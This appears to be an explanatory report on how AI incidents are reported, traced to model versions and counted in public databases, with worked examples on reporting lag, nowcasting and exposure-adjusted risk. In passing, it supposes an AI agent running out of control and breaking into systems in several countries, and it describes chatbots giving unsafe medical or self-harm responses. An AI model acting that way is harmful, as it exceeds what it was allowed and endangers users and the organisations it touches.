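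None of the three state laws requires the developer to notify the organisation its agent has harmed, unless that organisation is the right authority to receive an urgent warning. California's office may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or state agencies. The list doesn't include private companies or foreign governments, so a Dutch hospital would have to rely on the developer or a federal official choosing to tell it. New York's office may inform other governmental entities, a somewhat broader category.

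Other developers whose systems have the same fault will usually learn about it even later. Both states exempt the reports from public-records requests, and the offices publish only anonymous summaries once a year. The summaries begin in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. An incident reported to Illinois in January 2027 could therefore first appear in the state's public summary two years later.

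## How differences between training, usage and incident data add delay and error

Investigators may need weeks to explain an incident that a developer reported within hours. They have to match the report with records of what the model did and how the developer trained it, which different people keep for different purposes.

| | Data on training | Usage data | Incident data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit recorded | A run, a training step or a checkpoint | A request, a conversation or an agent's action | An event, whose limits depend on the definition |
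| Volume | Few large runs, but a great many log entries in each | Up to millions of interactions a day | From one or two to a few dozen new events a day in public databases |
| Holder | The developer, sometimes a cloud provider | The developer, the host or a business customer | Companies, regulators, victims and the press |
| Format | Numbers, settings and logs | Text, with times, account codes and tools used | Forms, news articles and other free text |
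| Sensitivity | Trade secrets | Users' privacy | Victims' privacy and companies' legal liability |
| Natural frequency | Every training step, or once per run for a compute report | Continuous | Irregular |
| Typical delay | Seconds for the developer, weeks for an authority | Seconds to days for the developer, months for outsiders | Days to months, sometimes years |

An analyst who needs training, usage and incident data together has to wait for the slowest of the three. If training records arrive after a day, usage totals after a week and incident reports after 60 days, the analyst can't combine them before day 60. Sending the usage totals live would not shorten the wait.

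### Tracing one harm to a training run

Suppose a pharmacy in New York runs a chat assistant built on another company's model. At 23:40 on 3 May, the assistant tells a customer to take twice the safe dose of a painkiller. The customer recovers and later complains about something the chatbot said "in early May". To find the cause, investigators need four links:

1. From the complaint to a conversation in the pharmacy's log
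2. From the conversation to a request in the developer's log
3. From the request to the version of the model that answered it
4. From that version to the training run that produced it

Investigators can link two records only if both contain the same identifier, such as a request number. If tracing an incident takes four links, and each exists in 80% of cases independently of the others, investigators can follow the whole chain in only 41% of cases.

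Without a request number, they have to search by time and content. If the developer handles 10 million requests a day, the first ten days of May contain 100 million candidates. Knowing the exact minute would reduce that to about 7,000. Searching for the painkiller's name would shorten either list, if the developer has kept the text.

Investigators must account for time zones when they compare records. The pharmacy uses local time, but the developer uses Coordinated Universal Time, which is four hours ahead of New York in May. Suppose the developer replaced version 7.1 with 7.2 at midnight universal time on 4 May. The conversation took place at 23:40 on 3 May in New York, which was 03:40 on 4 May in universal time, so 7.2 gave the answer. An investigator who overlooks the time difference will blame 7.1. The developer may then test the wrong version, fail to reproduce the answer and close the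 case while 7.2 continues to give dangerous advice.

Sidhu and colleagues recommend logging the model version with each input and output, and keeping a timestamped record of changes such as model updates and new tools. Their proposed incident form requires the model's name and version but has no field for the training run, so a regulator would still need the developer to supply the fourth link. The European Commission's template for high-risk systems identifies the product by its number in an EU database, its serial or batch number and its software version. These details may not be enough if the product contains another company's model, as the pharmacy's assistant does.

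### What counts as one incident, and when it ends

The public databases differ in which events they include. If a pharmacist had overheard the advice and stopped the customer in time, nobody would have been harmed. The AI Incident Database accepts such near misses. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) would call this a hazard, meaning an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Under the EU's AI Act, it would not be a serious incident.

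Databases also need a rule for counting repeated failures. If the assistant gives the same advice to 300 customers, an editor could record one incident or 300. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem. They are less worried about the many systems for sorting incidents by cause or harm, because one database can use several. Conflicting definitions are a bigger problem, because a definition can determine what a company must report.

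Even a single incident is hard to measure if its start and end are not defined. Suppose a faulty update enters an insurer's pricing model on 1 March. The first customer overpays on 9 March, an employee notices on 20 April, engineers repair the model on 22 April, and the last customer gets a refund on 30 June. The detection delay is 50 days if the incident started with the update and 42 if it started with the first overpayment. The incident lasted from 44 to 121 days, depending on which start is used and whether it ended with the repair or the last refund.

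The Commission's template doesn't make clear which dates to use. Sidhu and colleagues define the end of an incident as the day the system returned to normal functioning, which would be 22 April. This makes reports easier to compare, but it leaves out the ten weeks that some customers waited for their money. They define the start as when the incident "first occurred", which could still mean either 1 or 9 March.

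They also want reporters to mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. This matters when a company remembers only the month. If an incident started in March and somebody detected it in April, the detection delay could be anywhere from one to 60 days.

### Three databases, two sources

The AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and a tracker run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) are all public, but their counts are not all independent.

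| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Actual harm (incidents) and plausible future harm (hazards) | The same as the AI Incident Database |
| Source | Articles and documents submitted by contributors | International news from an aggregator | The AI Incident Database |
| Selection | Human editors | Language models | None of its own |
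| Classification | Several systems, none applied to every entry | Language models | Language models |
| Size in 2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | 1,600 incidents, at a later date |

The first two totals come from Mengesha and colleagues, who also found that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the AI Incident Database's 5,866 submissions. Most of these people submit articles they happen to read, so the count could change noticeably if a few of them changed their habits.

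The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an aggregator that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of the events concern AI. A small language model discards the irrelevant ones, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The methodology gives two figures for how many remain each day, around 10 in one place and an average of 30 in another.

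MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes how the MIT tracker classifies the AI Incident Database's entries by cause, type of risk and severity. Because both use the same entries, a trend that appears in both has not been confirmed by a second source.

The OECD's monitor collects articles for four days after an event. Mengesha and colleagues note that coverage can continue for months or years, so the monitor will probably treat later articles as a separate event. If a family sues a chatbot company eight months after a death, the monitor may count the death and the lawsuit as two incidents. It also writes each summary when it adds the event, so a severity rating from the first days may not reflect what investigators learn later.

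Duplicates and general articles about a problem can make a rise in incidents look much larger than it is. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for American cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed the duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

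The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates, but one entry can cover a class of events. The same search found 12 entries for 2025, which a language model estimated to represent 10,014 to 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of these came from two entries, one of which relied on OpenAI's figures about its users.

Usage and incident data reveal little about training. The MIT AI Risk Initiative classifies only 2% of reported incidents as having arisen before deployment. Outsiders rarely see what happens during training, and a fault that begins there may go unnoticed until the finished model harms someone.

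### How late the entries are

Abraham and colleagues measured reporting lag in the AI Incident Database and found a mean of 170 days for self-driving vehicles and a median of one day for deepfakes. A chart on the database's website also shows reporting lag, but it covers only the time between an incident and the publication of the first report about it. It excludes the additional time until a contributor submits that report and an editor approves it.

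The OECD gives a processing schedule but no measured lag. Its software runs daily and processes events from one to four days earlier. If journalists discover an event a year after it happened, it can enter the monitor within days of the first article and still be a year old.

Reporting lags for recent incidents look shorter than they are because the slower reports haven't arrived yet. On 1 December, for example, no known incident from November can have a lag of more than 30 days. An analyst who compares those lags with figures from two years earlier might wrongly conclude that reporting has become faster.

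Counting new entries avoids having to wait, but the count depends on when editors add incidents. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. Atherton's earlier roundup gave 108 for November 2025 to January 2026. Some of the added entries may describe older events, so the 37% rise doesn't show that 37% more incidents happened.

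### Nowcasting

Epidemiologists have the same problem with infections, because test results and hospital records arrive late. They use *nowcasting*, which estimates a recent total from the reports received so far:

estimated total = reports so far / share usually received by this point

If a database usually receives 40% of a month's incidents within a month, 20 reports imply about 50 incidents. The correction can change the apparent trend completely. Suppose an analyst looks at the last three months on 1 December:

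| Month | Reports so far | Share usually received | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 45 | 90% | 50 |
| October | 35 | 70% | 50 |
| November | 20 | 40% | 50 |

The raw counts suggest that incidents fell by more than half, but the estimates show no change.

The November estimate is uncertain even if the 40% figure is right. If there were 50 incidents and each had a 40% chance of appearing by then, the database would usually contain 13 to 27 of them. Dividing by 40% gives estimates from about 33 to 68. After a week, when perhaps 10% have arrived, each additional report raises the estimate by 10.

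A larger danger is that reporting habits change. Suppose a developer searches its November logs and discloses at once 30 incidents that would otherwise have been reported over the following months. The database now contains all 50 incidents, but an analyst who still assumes that only 40% have been reported will divide 50 by 0.4 and estimate a total of 125.

Faster routine reporting causes the same error. If new deadlines raise the share of reports received within a month from 40% to 80%, 50 incidents will produce 40 reports in that time, and the old formula, which divides by 40%, will give an estimate of 100 incidents. Officials might think incidents had doubled just as a reporting law came into force.

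Analysts can reduce the error by recording both the incident date and the report date, recalculating the share often, and keeping bulk disclosures separate. In the example, the 20 ordinary reports still give the correct estimate of 50. But if nobody would ever have reported the 30 cases from the logs, the true total is 80. Nowcasting estimates only the incidents that would eventually reach the database through its usual channels, and the Medicare breach might not have been one of them.

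A simpler approach is to wait before analysing recent data. The software that Mengesha and colleagues wrote for comparing recent periods skips the latest three months. That wait removes much of the problem for deepfakes, but it is too short for self-driving incidents if their mean lag is still close to six months.

### Separating harm from exposure

Even a complete count of incidents can't show whether AI has become more dangerous, because people may be using it more. The OECD points out that AI incidents have fallen as a percentage of all AI news, although they seem to be getting more attention. But news coverage is a poor substitute for use, because a month of articles about AI companies' share prices would lower the percentage without making any system safer.

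Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating *exposure*, the opportunity for harm to occur, separately from harm. The analyst first writes a precise question that names who or what is at risk, what exposes them to it, which harm to count and over what period. The next step is to estimate harm and exposure in two periods and compare their growth:

change in risk = (harm in period 2 / harm in period 1) / (exposure in period 2 / exposure in period 1)

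A result above 1 means that harm per unit of exposure has risen. Combined with the direction of exposure, it puts the question in one of four categories:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Risk per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the evidence is too weak or either trend is nearly flat, the question is unclassifiable. The analyst gives each estimate a range to allow for errors. A computer then draws many random values from these ranges to calculate how much weight to give each category.

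The method works best for self-driving cars. US regulators recorded 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, while the distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million. Crashes grew by a factor of 1.9 and miles by a factor of 3.3, so the crash risk per mile fell by about 42%. The simulation result was 91% for "mitigating".

The mileage for 2025 is a rough estimate. It depends on the market share of Waymo, the largest operator, for which the researchers averaged two figures, 49% and 68%. Using either figure alone gives between 4.4 and 7.5 crashes per million miles, compared with 9.4 in 2024, so the crash rate fell in both cases, but by very different amounts.

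A second case, on chatbots and self-harm, has a weaker basis. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations showing signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had tested how often its models responded badly to difficult conversations of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues applied both figures to all the main chatbots in the United States. They estimated that relevant conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and bad responses from 2.4 million to 4 million. Because harm grew more slowly than exposure, they classified the trend as mitigating, with a weight of 59%.

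But they calculated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by OpenAI's rate of bad responses, so the number of conversations largely cancelled out when they divided harm by exposure. The fall in risk from 60% to 33% is therefore mostly OpenAI's finding about its own models, applied to its competitors. The simulation also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, even though both depend on the number of conversations. The tests used difficult conversations, so the number of bad responses in ordinary use may be much lower than 4 million.

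The method often gives no answer for deliberate harm, because attackers don't publish how many people they target and failed attempts usually go unreported. In a case on deepfake investment scams, the language model estimated that 21 database entries for 2025 represented between 23 and 970,166 victims. The researchers left that case unclassified, along with cases on cyberattacks against large financial firms and wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors.

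Comparing two periods cancels out a constant bias. A database that captures 5% of harm in both years will still show the correct trend, but if it captures 10% in the second year, unchanged harm will appear to double. A large disclosure from old logs can distort this comparison as easily as it distorts a nowcast.

The method is also slow, mainly because its data come out late. Mengesha and colleagues say that evaluating a question takes one to two hours, but the FBI publishes its annual internet crime figures the following April. A type of fraud that began in January 2025 would not appear in them for 15 months. Annual comparisons also miss a problem that rises and falls within the year, so they suit policy decisions better than decisions about stopping an attack.

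### Common forms and raw reports

Reports would be easier to compare if every company used the same form, but someone has to fill it in, often while still dealing with the incident. Suppose a regulator receives 300 free-text reports a month, and an analyst needs 20 minutes to sort each one by model and type of harm. Sorting them all takes 100 hours, or two and a half weeks for one person. A common form might delay each report by two days but let a computer count the reports as they arrive. The regulator would get its monthly total sooner, but free text would still be better for reporting a break-in that is under way, because the report would arrive earlier.

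Detailed forms can also make early reports less accurate. On the first day, a category such as "user error" may be only a guess, and it may stay in the database if nobody corrects it. The OECD and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, have proposed forms that record causes by category from the start. The Commission begins with open questions and leaves the definite cause for the final report, but Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions without guidance can produce uninformative answers.

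Staged reports, like those under NIS2, would avoid much of this if every authority asked for the same short first message. It could contain an incident number, the model's name and version, the time and time zone, one sentence about what happened, who might be affected, whether it is continuing and whom to contact. Later reports would add whatever investigators need from each kind of data:

| Kind of data | Detail in later reports |
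|---|---|
| Training | Run number, checkpoint, tasks and reward settings |
| Usage | Request numbers, coded account number, tools used, relevant text |
| Incident | Who suffered harm and how much, when it stopped, what repaired it |

The form by Sidhu and colleagues follows a similar plan, with one number linking the first report to later ones, but it is too long for an emergency warning. Seventeen items, including the system's intended use and the suspected causes, have an asterisk, which usually marks a required field. A company could list the causes as unknown, but it would still have to read through the form while an agent might be out of control.

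The incident number helps only if everyone uses the same one. If an agent breaks into systems in Singapore, Australia and Germany and each government assigns its own number, a combined database may list the one incident as three. The first authority to receive a report could issue the number, and the developer could then include it in reports to the others.

A victim, such as the pharmacy's customer, can't know which model version gave the advice. The assistant could show a reference number with each answer, which the customer could copy into a complaint. Only the pharmacy and developer could look up the number, which would limit the privacy risk if outsiders saw it.

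### Letting machines sort the text

If language models can sort free text reliably, reporters can describe incidents in their own words and let the recipient categorize them. Only small studies have measured how well language models sort reports of AI incidents.

MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight models with two human experts on ten incidents. The experts often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.31 on the severity of harm and 0.56 on the risk level under the EU's AI Act, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They then discussed their differences and agreed on one answer for each incident, which served as the standard for the models.

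Several models matched the joint answers on severity at least as well as the experts had matched each other. On the EU risk level, four of the eight models did worse than chance. With rewritten instructions, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, equalled or exceeded the experts' level of agreement on all five classifications. But the researchers developed those instructions on the same ten incidents, so the result may not hold for others. With only ten incidents, a single changed answer also moves some scores by ten percentage points.

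Mengesha and colleagues ran a similar check on their own tool, with three or four human raters for each of two questions. Agreement on whether an incident fully matched a question was slightly higher between the model and the raters than among the raters. Agreement on whether a self-driving incident had caused the specified harm was lower between the model and the raters (0.51) than among the raters (0.80).

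These studies measure agreement rather than accuracy. If a news article leaves out the cause, two experts and a model can all make the same wrong guess.

A model can also classify the same entry differently on repeated runs. In the MIT test, Opus 4.6 gave the same answer on 94% of repeated classifications, and the least consistent model did so on 69%. If a database's maintainers switch models or instructions, they should reclassify the old entries, or the change may look like a trend. The OECD changed its method in November 2024 and has been relabelling its earlier incidents for this reason.

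Machines save the most time in reclassification. In 2024, people had applied one detailed harm classification to only 214 entries in the AI Incident Database, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). If an expert needs half an hour per incident, classifying 1,600 incidents would take 800 hours.

Classifying new entries takes much less work. The 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 average fewer than two a day, and one person could classify a day's entries in under an hour. For a database of this size, machine sorting hardly reduces the delay, and an editor could check every label. At the same rate, the OECD's 1,000 events a day would take about 500 hours of work each day, so people could check only a sample and the most serious cases.
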